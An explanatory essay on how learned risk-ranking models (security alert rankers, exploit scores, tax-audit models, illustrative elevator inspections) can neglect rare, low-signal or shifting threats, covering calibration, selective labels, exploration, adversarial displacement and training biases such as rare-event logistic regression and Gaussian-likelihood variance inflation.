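# Do learned risk prioritizers neglect irregular and low-signal threats?

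## What is a learned risk prioritizer, and what would it mean for one to neglect a threat?

A learned risk prioritizer is a model trained on records of past incidents to score cases or hazards, so that people attend to the highest-scoring ones first. Organizations use such models when they have more cases than their staff can examine. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites research in which large organizations see up to 232 security incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them. The inspection budget is the number of cases that staff can examine in a given period, and the model is meant to help them use it well.

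Three examples give an idea of the range:

- **Software flaws to patch.** EPSS, a public scoring system that Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, describe, estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a published flaw within 30 days.
- **Tax returns to audit.** The US Internal Revenue Service has used classification models to help pick returns since the 1970s, according to Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*.
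- **AI failures to investigate.** Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, rank 2,034 recorded AI incidents and show a product team the five most relevant to what it is building.

Any of these models may learn best from threats that happened often and left clear traces, and may neglect the others.

### From incident to cutoff

The process starts when a person or a sensor records an incident, so a harm that nobody notices never enters it. The record holds features, which are the observable facts about the case. Freitas and colleagues built a ranker for Microsoft Defender, a security product, where the features include the severity of the alarm, the attack technique and whether a critical machine was involved.

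The label is the outcome that the model learns to predict. For a tax return, it is what the auditor found. For a software flaw, it is whether sensors detected an attempted attack. Labels stand in for what people care about, sometimes only indirectly. In RiskLens, the language model GPT-4o rated 50,000 pairings of a product with an incident on six scales, and the average rating became the label. That label measures relevance as judged by a language model and does not include any harm outcome.

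Often a label exists only for the cases someone chose to examine, a situation known as selective labels. A closely related problem in medicine, verification bias, arises when doctors give the definitive test only to some patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the link between the two.

Then comes the fitting. A common form of model gives each feature a weight, adds the weighted features up and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

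score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here the x's are the features, the w's are their weights and b is a baseline. Training adjusts the weights until the scores are as close as possible to the labels. The original version of RiskLens has this form. Eight of its features equal 1 when the product and the incident share an attribute, such as industry, and a ninth measures how similar their descriptions are.

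Defender's ranker learns differently, without harm labels. It weights a feature by its rarity, as log((N+1)/(n+1)), where N is the number of incidents in the past 30 days and n is the number that contain the feature. With a million incidents and natural logarithms, a feature present in 10,000 of them gets a weight of about 4.6, and one present in 100 gets about 9.2. Security researchers then adjust some weights by hand, mostly downward, because rare alerts are often harmless. A feature that never appeared in the training window gets zero weight until a later training round, although the formula would have given it the largest weight. Freitas and colleagues made this exception deliberately, so that unfamiliar data could not push an incident up the queue arbitrarily. The model retrains daily, so this delay should be short.

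Finally, the model scores new cases, and staff work down the list until the budget runs out. The score at which they stop is the cutoff. Budgets can be tight. In one dataset that Jacobs and colleagues cite, the median company fixed 15.5% of its open software flaws in a month. A tight budget limits even a perfect model, and Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, calculate that limit for public programs that screen people for support. If a share β of the population is at risk and the agency can screen a smaller share α, perfect predictions find α/β of those at risk. An agency that wants to reach the poorest 5% but can screen only 1% of the population will therefore miss at least four in five of them, however good its model is.

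### Calibration, coverage and efficiency

Suppose a city has 150 elevators and its inspectors can visit 30 a month. A model trained on past faults has scored each elevator by how likely it is to have a dangerous fault now.

| Elevators | Score | Number | Faults predicted | Actual faults | Inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent breakdown | 60% | 10 | 6 | 6 | yes |
| Overdue for service | 20% | 20 | 4 | 4 | yes |
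| Old design, no complaints | 5% | 40 | 2 | 2 | no |
| New design, no complaints | 5% | 20 | 1 | 4 | no |
| Just overhauled, no complaints | 5% | 60 | 3 | 0 | no |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 16 | 30 |

Efficiency is the share of examined cases that prove to be real threats. The inspectors visit 30 elevators and find 10 faults, so efficiency is 33%. Coverage is the share of real threats that receive attention. The inspectors find 10 of the 16 actual faults, so coverage is 62.5%. Statisticians call these measures precision and recall. A real city would have to inspect all 150 elevators to know the total number of faults, so it can always compute its efficiency but can usually only estimate its coverage.

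A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. This model is perfectly calibrated, since faults were present in 60% of the elevators that scored 60%, 20% of those that scored 20%, and 5% (six) of the 120 that scored 5%. Calibration is separate from ranking. If the model halved every score, the order of the list, coverage and efficiency would stay the same, but the city would expect eight faults when there are sixteen. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, likewise notes that two models can rank patients almost equally well and differ sharply in calibration.

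A model can pass a coarse calibration check and still fail a finer one. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), arrange definitions of calibration in a hierarchy, the weakest of which requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall rate of events. The elevator model passes that check (sixteen predicted, sixteen found) and the stricter check at each score, but it fails when the elevators scored at 5% are split by type. The new design had faults in 20% of cases and the overhauled elevators had none, so the errors cancelled out in the average. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) addresses this problem with a stronger requirement called multicalibration, under which a model must be calibrated within every group in a specified family of groups.

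### Rare, low-signal and irregular

Discussions of neglected threats tend to conflate rare, low-signal and irregular threats. A rare threat has few cases. A low-signal threat has observable features that barely distinguish it from harmless cases. An irregular threat changes in its timing, form or warning signs, so past cases are a poor guide to future ones. The threats people fear most may have all three properties, but each can occur without the others.

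Two of the examples involve software flaws. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, studied 25,159 flaws, of which 283 had "weaponized" attack code, meaning code already built into an attack toolkit. Attackers exploited 37.1% of those 283, compared with 3.7% of all the flaws. Exploited flaws with weaponized code are therefore rare, at about 105 cases, or four in a thousand of all the flaws studied. They are also easy to rank, because weaponized code is such a strong sign of exploitation.

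In the same data, 5,317 flaws carried the tag "web", and attackers exploited 4.9% of them. That is roughly 260 flaws, more than a quarter of all those with a recorded attack, so the threat is common. Judged by the tag, it is also low-signal. The tag's weight in the fitted model was 0.06 with a standard error of 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the tag is almost no help in deciding which flaw to fix first.

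Phishing email is an example of a threat that is irregular but not low-signal. It arrives every day, and a filter trained on this week's messages may easily separate it from ordinary mail. Next month the fraudsters imitate a different bank and use a different kind of link, so the features the filter learned no longer identify phishing. Such a change in the relationship between features and harm is usually called drift.

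Confusing these properties can reverse a ranking. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) reports tests of scoring rules for security alerts, including one that favors rare alerts and one that favors irregularly timed alerts. In two of the datasets, both rules ranked harmless alerts above real ones nearly every time. A rare attack can set off thousands of alerts, but the rules were based on the assumption that alerts from real attacks are rare. In one of the two datasets, two types of real alert made up 95% of the total and came in a few bursts.

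The properties also interact. Denil and Trappenberg (2011), in *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance*, tested a standard classifier, the support vector machine, on data in which one class was scarce (rarity) and the two classes overlapped (low signal). Neither problem had an unexpectedly strong effect alone, but together they hurt performance more than their separate effects would suggest. So when a model does badly on a threat that is both rare and low-signal, we can't tell from the failure alone which property caused it, and collecting more examples may help less than improving the sensors.

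### Three forms of neglect

A threat can miss out on attention because of low rank, meaning that the model scores it correctly but the score falls below the cutoff. The two faults among the 40 old elevators are examples. The model gave each of those elevators a 5% chance of a fault, and 5% of them had one. Inspectors could confirm that the scores are right by visiting a random sample of elevators from below the cutoff and finding faults at about the predicted rate. A larger budget would catch these faults, but it would take about twenty visits to find each one.

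An underestimate is a probability or severity that the model puts below the true value. For example, the model gives the new elevators a score of 5% when their true rate is 20%. The same random sample would reveal this if the inspectors tallied results by type of elevator, because faults in the new elevators would turn up more often than predicted. Correcting the score to 20% would tie the new elevators with the overdue ones, and 30 visits would still find ten faults on average, though some would be different faults. With 50 visits, however, inspectors would find 14 faults using the corrected list and about 11 using the uncorrected one.

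The third form is the missing record, where nobody ever inspected, reported or labeled the threat, so the model cannot learn it. All six faults below the cutoff are absent from the city's files unless an accident exposes them, so a clerk who calculated coverage from those files would get ten out of ten. If next year's model treats uninspected elevators as sound, the missing records will produce new underestimates, so the same threat can be neglected in more than one way. Sources that don't depend on the ranking can reveal missing records, such as hospital injury reports or random inspections (the US tax agency audits a random sample of returns alongside the suspicious ones). The web flaws may be an example of missing records. Jacobs and colleagues noted in 2019 that sensors rarely carry a separate detection signature for each common web flaw, so attacks on these flaws can go unlabeled, and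 the true rate of exploitation may be higher than 4.9%.

Lambros and Wilson (2026) give a likely AI example in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which compares a vote of about 29 practitioners with a ranking from 6,639 labeled incidents. The practitioners ranked persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants hostile content in what an AI system remembers between sessions, 4th out of 20. The incident data put it 16th. Lambros and Wilson suggest that the threat is too new to be well represented in public records, which is plausible. The practitioners might also be overrating it, and the incident data are too sparse to settle the question, since they are compatible with any rank from 6th to 20th. A gap between experts and records is a reason to look for unrecorded attacks, but it doesn't establish that there are any.

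Every prioritizer misses some threats, so *systematic* neglect has to mean more than scattered misses. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats the measurement. For a risk score, this means an error whose direction someone could predict before seeing the outcomes, such as scores that are too low for a particular kind of threat. A threat can also rank predictably low when its score is accurate, in which case there is no error to correct.

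One bad month is weak evidence that a prioritizer consistently underestimates a group's risk. If the new elevators each had a 5% chance of a fault, four or more faults among twenty would still occur about 1.6% of the time, and a city that divided its elevators into sixty such groups should expect about one result like that by chance. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* accordingly asks for accuracy only on groups that someone could have identified from the data at hand, not on groups that become visible after the fact. To confirm the pattern, the city would need to name the new design in advance and find the same shortfall in fresh inspections. If it did, it could correct that group's scores by multiplying them by four, at least until the elevators changed.

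## When is it right to rank a low-signal threat low?

A model can score every case correctly and still leave a whole class of threats unexamined. Suppose 10,000 cases arrive in a month, of which 100 are hazard A, 100 are hazard B and 9,800 are harmless. A's warning sign appears in 90% of A cases and 1% of harmless ones. B's sign appears in 30% of B cases and 5% of harmless ones. No case shows both signs, and neither hazard shows the other's sign.

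| Sign | A cases | B cases | Harmless | Total | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's sign | 90 | 0 | 98 | 188 | 48% |
| B's sign | 0 | 30 | 490 | 520 | 5.8% |
| Neither | 10 | 70 | 9,212 | 9,292 | 0.9% |

A model that uses the last column as its scores is perfectly calibrated. If staff can examine 188 cases, they will look at every case with A's sign and find 90 A cases and no B cases. The two hazards are equally common, so B ranks low because its sign is weak, not because it is rare.

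This ranking is right if a B case does the same damage as an A case, because an A case takes about two examinations to find and a B case takes about 17. If staff spent the whole budget on cases with B's sign, they would find about 11 threats instead of 90. A budget of 708 examinations would cover all cases with either sign and catch 30 of the B cases. The other 70 look just like 9,212 harmless cases, so reordering the list can't help find them and only a better sign could.

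Examinations also burden people who turn out to be harmless. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* describes police officers who frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. If they had frisked only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon, they could have recovered almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks.

### When one hazard does more harm

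The argument for putting A first depends on the two hazards being equally harmful. If they aren't, staff should rank threats by expected harm, which is the probability of a threat multiplied by the damage it would do. If hazard A does 1 unit of harm and hazard B does h units, the expected harm is 0.48 for a case with A's sign and 0.058 × h for a case with B's sign. B should then rank first if h is above about 8.3.

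Just below h = 8.3 staff find no B cases, and just above it they find no A cases, so ranking by expected harm doesn't guarantee that every hazard gets some attention. Near the switch, though, the choice makes little difference to the total harm prevented. At h = 10, spending the whole budget on B's sign prevents about 108 units of harm, and spending it all on A's sign prevents 90. An even split prevents 99, so an agency that wants some coverage of both hazards can have it while preventing only about 9 fewer units than the best option.

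Customs offices face this problem in practice because small and large false declarations are both fraud. The model in *GraphFC* (2023) therefore predicts both whether a shipment is fraudulent and how much revenue is at stake.

Tax audits give the best evidence that treating unequal harms as equal can be a serious mistake. Black and colleagues trained models on about 72,000 randomly selected US tax returns and let each model choose 0.644% of taxpayers to audit. When the label was whether someone had understated their tax by more than $200, a $300 error counted as much as a $300,000 one, and the audits chosen by the stronger models brought in about $3.6 billion. When the label was the amount understated, revenue rose to $10 billion, although a larger share of audits (20–23%) found nothing to correct. The yes-or-no label also steered audits toward people on lower incomes, partly because their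 misreporting was easier to predict. High earners' misreporting was harder to predict but larger, much like hazard B when h is high.

Forcing the yes-or-no model to have equal error rates across income groups was a poor substitute for measuring the harm. Revenue fell to as little as $600 million.

Cost also affects whether a low rank is right. An audit of someone in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, and when Black and colleagues ranked returns by predicted yield per dollar spent, nearly all the audits went to people with lower incomes. That is efficient if revenue is the only goal. But those audits are cheap partly because the tax agency chose to conduct them by mail and to treat a failure to reply as an admission, so the ranking partly reflects the agency's policy.

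### What examining a B case teaches

An examination also produces a label, which may improve later rankings. Suppose a B case is six times as harmful as an A case, so B should come first if its sign indicates more than an 8% chance of harm. Staff aren't sure of the 5.8% figure and think the true rate is equally likely to be 1.6% or 10%. On current knowledge, A still comes first.

Suppose staff now try 50 cases with B's sign. If the rate is 10%, they should find about five B cases, and if it is 1.6%, they will most likely find none or one. The trial means preventing about 6.5 fewer units of harm. But if the rate turns out to be 10%, moving the budget to B prevents about 23 more units in every later month, so the trial is worth the risk. If B were only twice as harmful as A, neither rate would put it first, so the result would not change what staff do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic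 Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make the general point that information has no value if it cannot change a decision.

Without such trials, a model can stay wrong indefinitely. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer whose claims had two features, each with a true weight of 1. The insurer's starting guess was 2 and 1. When it always investigated the claim most likely to be fraudulent, every claim it picked had both features at their maximum. The insurer could learn only the sum of the two weights from such claims, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the results as well as the true ones. After 1,000 investigations, the estimates had settled on wrong values. When the insurer drew claims at random, favoring higher-scoring ones, the estimates approached the true weights.

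*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites a test on credit card data in which picking the likeliest frauds was also the best way to learn. That makes sense if frauds are scarce and resemble one another. In the two-hazard example, however, staff would learn nothing about B's sign from a hundred more A cases. The same paper suggests that investigators search for examples themselves when frauds are very rare and come in distinct types.

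Uncertainty by itself is also not a good reason to examine a case. The outcome of a case with A's sign is nearly a coin flip, but staff who already know the 48% rate learn little from examining one more. B's sign is worth a trial because staff don't know its rate. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested an audit rule that gave extra priority to tax returns on which the parts of a model disagreed. The rule led to more audits of high earners, whose returns the model predicted less accurately, and brought in no more money. Auditing the returns with the highest predictions did well on revenue, but it gave badly biased estimates of total misreporting unless the agency added some random audits.

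### Threats that move to where nobody looks

Smugglers, unlike worn elevator cables, may respond to the inspection schedule. Suppose A and B are two smuggling methods, and smugglers start switching to B because they notice that customs never catches anyone using it. Even if the office retrains its model as they switch and the model stays perfectly calibrated, B's sign ranks below A's until about 88 of the 100 smugglers using A have switched. By then, each sign indicates about a 10% chance of a threat, and the same 188 examinations find about 19 of the 200 threats, down from 90.

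Brown and Cox describe a case in which the attacker doesn't even need to know the ranking. An attack has a 60% chance of succeeding at a northern port and a 30% chance at a southern one, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting deaths to 200,000 at either. The north looks like the obvious target, so a defender who relies on the ranking would put all the protection there.

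But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether the northern attack would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, and the attacker would then go south. Heavy protection for the north now saves 540,000 lives on average, while light protection for both saves 576,000. Concentrating on the north is still right if the attacker can learn only a little beforehand. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. In that model, a defender should concentrate resources on the sites where they do the most good if the threat is random, but spread them to protect the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an adversary.

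The evidence on how far real offenders move is mixed. In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) studied a Philippine customs reform that cracked down on one method of avoiding import duties, but only for shipments from some countries. Use of that method fell, but importers shifted to another, and Yang could not rule out that total avoidance stayed the same. However, *Popping the balloon effect*, a review of drug law enforcement, concludes that displacement is less extensive and less harmful than people often claim. I expect displacement to depend on how easily offenders can switch methods and how quickly they notice what the authorities check. Where they can switch easily and notice quickly, an accurate score is not enough to justify ranking B low.

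### Why a list of missed disasters does not prove bias

Looking up a model's scores only after disasters can make correct scores look much too low. In the two-hazard example, a list of the month's missed threats would contain 100 B cases and 10 A cases. All the B cases were harmful, and their average score was 2.3%. Every score was correct, but the list leaves out the 9,702 harmless cases that had the same scores.

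Grouping cases by how they turned out makes almost any calibrated forecast look biased. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of groceries that sold no units on a given day. The shop's forecasts for these items could only have been too high, since expected sales are never below zero. Tichy's solution is an ordinary calibration check, which groups items by their forecast instead.

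Judging forecasts only on the events that happened also rewards forecasters who over-warn. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with a simulation. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all outcomes, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the first forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. Those outcomes averaged about 2.1, but the first forecaster's predictions for them averaged only about 0.7, because the outcomes were high partly through unforeseeable luck.

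The reversal disappeared when the signal was strong, so a list of misses is most misleading for low-signal threats. A miss can also have personal consequences for the people who assess the risk. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal.

A recent dispute over weather forecasting involves the same problem. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that HRES, a European model built on physical equations, had smaller errors than AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, then showed that which model does better depends on the measure. HRES generally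 did better when they scored forecasts only on the records that occurred, but at longer lead times the AI models did better on a measure that also penalized false alarms.

The two kinds of model make different mistakes. HRES missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of the records it forecast were false alarms. Aurora, one of the AI models, missed 73%, but only 29% of the records it forecast were false alarms. The measure that favored the AI models isn't neutral either, since it can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. When Biegert and colleagues separated calibration from the ability to tell cases apart, they found all the models about equally informative.

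This doesn't refute the earlier result. Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran further checks. One compared errors only where HRES and an AI model both forecast a record, which leaves out false alarms that HRES raised alone. A better check compared efficiency at each level of coverage, so that false alarms counted, and HRES still performed better. The studies used different years and partly different models, so it remains unclear whether HRES is better at spotting records.

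### What a fair test needs

A fair test includes false alarms and harmless cases as well as disasters. As with the elevators, it needs some randomly chosen cases from below the cutoff. The tester must also name any subgroup in advance, for example as "cases with B's sign" rather than "cases that turned out to be B."

The tester then has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, point out that no single measure suits every use of a forecast. For forecasts that give probabilities, one good option is to compare the probability assigned to an extreme outcome with what happened in every case. When Lerch and colleagues scored their simulated forecasters this way, the extremist's average penalty was 0.575 and the good forecaster's was 0.018. The tester should also compare rival rankings under the same inspection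 budget and weight each threat they find by the harm it would have done.

For hazard B, staff could examine a random 200 of the 520 cases that show its sign. If the model's score of 5.8% is correct, about 12 of the 200 should be B cases. Finding 25 would be strong evidence that the model underestimates the hazard, and a list of missed B cases could not provide that evidence.

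## Does training underestimate rare and noisy hazards, and can recalibration correct it?

Suppose staff examine 200 cases with B's sign and find 25 threats, when the model predicted about 12. Doubling the score would be a reasonable stopgap, but a lasting correction depends on what went wrong in training. Rare events, noisy measurements, shrinkage toward an average and the choice of loss function (the penalty that training tries to minimize) can all lower a hazard's score, though sometimes the lower score is correct.

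### Too few events

Logistic regression, the weighted-sum model described earlier, goes wrong in a predictable direction when it has few events to learn from. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, showed that its baseline b tends to come out too low. In a simple version with one feature of known weight, the average error in the baseline is roughly

(p − 0.5) / (n × p × (1 − p))

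where n is the number of cases and p is the share that are events. When events are rare, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events. With 5 events in 1,000 cases, the baseline is about 0.1 too low, which turns a probability of 0.50% into about 0.45%. With 50 events in 1,000 cases, probabilities come out only about one hundredth too low. Subtracting the estimated error from the baseline corrects it and takes no new data.

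The number of events matters more than their rarity. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, sees a problem with 20 events in 1,000 cases but none with 2,000 events in 100,000 cases, although both rates are 2%.

King and Zeng also corrected scores for uncertainty about the weights. At low probabilities, an overestimate of the weighted sum raises the score by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Averaging over the uncertainty therefore adds approximately

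(0.5 − p) × p × (1 − p) × V

to a score of p, where V is the variance of that case's weighted sum. If p is 2% and the sum has a standard error of 0.5, the score rises to about 2.2%. With a standard error of 1, it rises to about 2.9%. Unusual combinations of features tend to have the largest V, so this correction can move odd cases up the list. A change to the baseline shifts every case alike and leaves the order as it was.

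The corrections can matter even in large datasets. In simulations with 20,000 cases and about 30 events, King and Zeng's corrected scores differed from the ordinary ones by up to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the feature value. With 500 cases and about 14 events, they differed by up to about 3 points.

Logistic regression's average score always equals the rate of events in its training data, so these results don't mean that it underestimates the total number of rare events. In the simulations, when the baseline was too low, the feature's weight was usually too high, which compensated. That combination makes the weighted sum too low for cases with weak warning signs and too high for cases with strong ones, so the underestimation tends to fall on low-signal threats.

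An estimate can also be low more often than high and still be right on average. For example, a hazard with a true rate of 1% might be estimated from a record of 200 cases by dividing events by cases. About 13% of such records contain no events, so the estimate is zero. Overall, the estimate is too low 40% of the time and too high 32%, but its mean is exactly 1% because the overestimates are larger on average. King and Zeng's recommended score, by contrast, is too high on average for rare events, but they prefer it because its typical error is smaller.

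A common alternative, penalized likelihood, builds the correction into the fitting. With no features, this is equivalent to adding half an event and half a non-event to the record, so a hazard with no events in 200 cases scores 0.25% instead of zero. The University of Notre Dame's *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* summarizes Leitgöb's findings that King and Zeng's correction somewhat overcorrected in samples below 200, while penalized likelihood seemed unbiased even with very few events. Penalized likelihood also works when a feature perfectly separates events from non-events, whereas ordinary fitting pushes that feature's weight toward infinity.

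### Noisy measurements

Random error in a feature shrinks the weight that a model learns for it, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. In a linear regression with one feature, the noise multiplies the weight by

var(true) / (var(true) + var(noise))

where var(true) is how much the quantity itself varies between cases and var(noise) is the variance of the measurement error. For yes-or-no outcomes the formula is only approximate. If the vibration of a city's elevators has a variance of 4, and the sensors add noise with a variance of 4, the model learns half the true weight.

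The halved weight is usually correct for ranking elevators, even though it looks like neglect. When such a sensor reads 4 units above average, the elevator's true vibration is on average only 2 units above, and the rest is noise. Restoring the full weight would send inspectors to elevators because of sensor errors.

The weight is wrong when noise differs between cases and the model ignores the difference. Suppose half the elevators have these old sensors and half have new ones, whose noise has a variance of 1. A model with a single weight for both will learn 4 / (4 + 2.5), or about 62% of the true weight. It will treat a reading 4 above average as a true excess of about 2.5. The correct estimates are 2.0 for an old sensor and 3.2 for a new one, so the model overestimates the excess for elevators with old sensors and underestimates it for those with new ones.

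Separate weights would fix that error, but a dangerous elevator with an old sensor would still rank too low. If its true vibration is 4 above average, its estimate will average 2.0, against 3.2 for an equally dangerous elevator with a new sensor. The estimate is not too low given the old sensor's readings, so only a better sensor can correct the elevator's rank. If the city installs better sensors, it must also retrain the model, because the old weight would be too small.

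To correct for unequal noise, the city can shrink each reading toward the average by a fraction based on its sensor's noise, and then fit the model. This requires estimating each sensor's noise, for instance from repeated readings of the same elevator. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes a related method, Deming regression, for data in which each point has its own measurement error. That method estimates how the outcome relates to the true quantity rather than to the noisy reading, so anyone using it for ranking still has to shrink the readings.

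### Scores pulled toward an average

A hazard with little history needs some starting assumption. Suppose a model treats every hazard as if it had already caused 1 incident in 100 exposures, where an exposure is an occasion on which the hazard could have caused an incident. Its score is then

(1 + incidents) / (100 + exposures)

A hazard with 2 incidents in 20 exposures scores 2.5%, and one with 200 in 2,000 scores 9.6%, although both have a raw rate of 10%.

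Whether 2.5% is an underestimate depends on how similar hazards behave. If they average 1% and vary as much as the assumption implies, then those with 2 incidents in 20 exposures have an average true rate of 2.5%, because most of them have had bad luck. But if this hazard belongs to a new kind with a true rate of 10%, its score is a quarter of the true rate, and the error shrinks slowly. The score will reach 5% after about 80 exposures and 9% after about 800.

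The remedy is to base the starting assumption on similar hazards, which requires enough of them to estimate both their average rate and how much their rates vary. Checking the uncertainty behind the score also helps. Under the original assumption, the hazard that scores 2.5% still has about a 6% chance of a true rate above 5%, which may justify some trial inspections if an incident would be very harmful.

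Ranking by raw rates can create the opposite problem. If 1,000 small categories have 20 exposures each and 1,000 large ones have 2,000 each, all with a true rate of 1%, about 818 of the small categories will have no incidents. About 165 will have one, for a raw rate of 5%, and about 17 will have two or more, for a rate of at least 10%. Nearly all the large categories will have rates between 0.5% and 1.7%. Small categories will therefore fill about the top 182 places and the bottom 818, and an agency that inspects the top 100 will inspect only small categories.

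Shrinkage reduces this effect, but its strength has to suit the data. A starting assumption of 1 incident in 100 gives small categories with zero, one or two incidents scores of 0.8%, 1.7% and 2.5%, so the unlucky ones still rank highest. An assumption of 10 incidents in 1,000 has the same average but more weight, and gives scores of 0.98%, 1.08% and 1.18%. Noise in a small record can therefore cause a hazard to be ranked too high or too low. Raw rates give many small categories too much attention, and heavy shrinkage can hide one that is dangerous.

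### When training discounts the hardest cases

Some models predict an amount, such as the cost of an incident, together with a variance that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. The usual way to train them is by Gaussian likelihood, which gives each case the penalty

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the actual amount, μ is the prediction and σ² is the predicted variance. Each case then pulls its prediction toward the truth with a force of (y − μ)/σ², so the error counts for less when the predicted variance is large.

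Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found that training a network to predict variance along with a value can perpetuate poor fits. Where the network fits badly, training raises the variance to match the squared error, and the higher variance weakens the pull on the prediction. Once the variance equals the squared error, the pull is 1 divided by the error, so a case that the model misses by 10 units pulls a tenth as hard as one that it misses by 1 unit. Under ordinary squared error, it would pull ten times as hard.

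The problem appears on a simple sine wave, 0.4 sin(2πx), with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error found the best fit within 100,000 updates, but one trained with Gaussian likelihood still fitted the wave poorly after 10 million. Changing the optimizer never brought typical errors below 0.1, ten times the noise's standard deviation.

Training first produced roughly the best straight line, with a variance large enough to cover the wave. Errors above and below the line balanced, so little pushed the network away from it. The network then began to fit the wave from the left, and the variance shrank there, which gave those points still more weight. Seitzer and colleagues describe this effect as a change in how often training samples each point. In the badly fitted region, the effective chance of drawing a given point fell to about 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻³ under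 uniform sampling.

The neglected points can be the important ones. In a simulated task called ObjectSlide, a network had to predict how an object would move in response to an agent's action. Training with a Gaussian likelihood produced very accurate predictions for easy cases but left a long tail of hard cases with high variance. Seitzer and colleagues found that the hard cases were the most important to get right, because they captured the less trivial physical interactions. A model of incident costs might likewise treat a complicated kind of failure as noise.

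Their correction, β-NLL, multiplies each case's penalty by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant during the update. The pull on the prediction becomes (y − μ)/σ^(2−2β). A β of 0 gives the original method, and a β of 1 gives the same pull as squared error. They recommend starting with 0.5. At that setting, the typical error fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064 on ObjectSlide and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 on a simulated robot arm.

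Squared error was about as good on both tasks, at 0.0068 and 0.00103. It was best, or statistically tied for best, on all twelve standard datasets tested, compared with seven for β-NLL with β = 0.5 and five for the original method. An organization that needs only the expected loss can therefore avoid the problem by using squared error.

Discounting a case is also sensible when its outcome is unpredictable. To check whether it is, developers could retrain the model with squared error and compare the two models' errors on new cases from the high-variance region. If the errors fall substantially, the region was hard to fit and not just noisy. Models that predict only whether an incident will happen don't usually discount poorly fitted cases in this way. In logistic regression, the size of the gradient with respect to the weighted sum is the difference between a case's label and its score, so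 a real threat that scores 1% has a gradient of 0.99, almost the maximum of 1.

### Later tests of the same problem

More recent evidence on Gaussian likelihood is mixed. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) describes the same danger, that a network may assign high variance to poor predictions instead of improving them. In *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested rare outcomes directly on two sets of face photographs labeled by age and one set of virus proteins labeled by how well they function. For labels with fewer than 20 training examples, Gaussian likelihood had a larger average error than squared error on all three datasets (25.8 against 25.5 years, 14.3 against 13.4 years, and 7.9 against 7.4 units of protein fitness). But it was also about 3% worse on common ages, so its disadvantage was not consistently specific to rare ones.

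Zhou and colleagues' own method, DUO, trains the prediction and the variance separately and reduced those three errors to 22.9, 9.9 and 4.1. Training them separately doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Without DUO's extra weight for rare and uncertain cases, it did slightly worse on both sets of photographs than a comparable version that trained the two together.

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, found no such failure in modern networks trained until the predictions stopped improving. On another set of face photographs, the average age error was 4.86 years with Gaussian likelihood and 4.88 with a constant variance. They suspect that earlier researchers sometimes stopped training too soon, when the likelihood looked best but the predictions were still poor. But their comparison averages over whole test sets, so it could miss a small region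 with bad predictions.

Jordahn and colleagues found that the predicted variances shrank almost to zero, which made the networks badly overconfident. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) explains that a network flexible enough to fit a training point exactly can increase the likelihood without limit by shrinking the variance there. Jordahn and colleagues corrected the variances using data held back from training.

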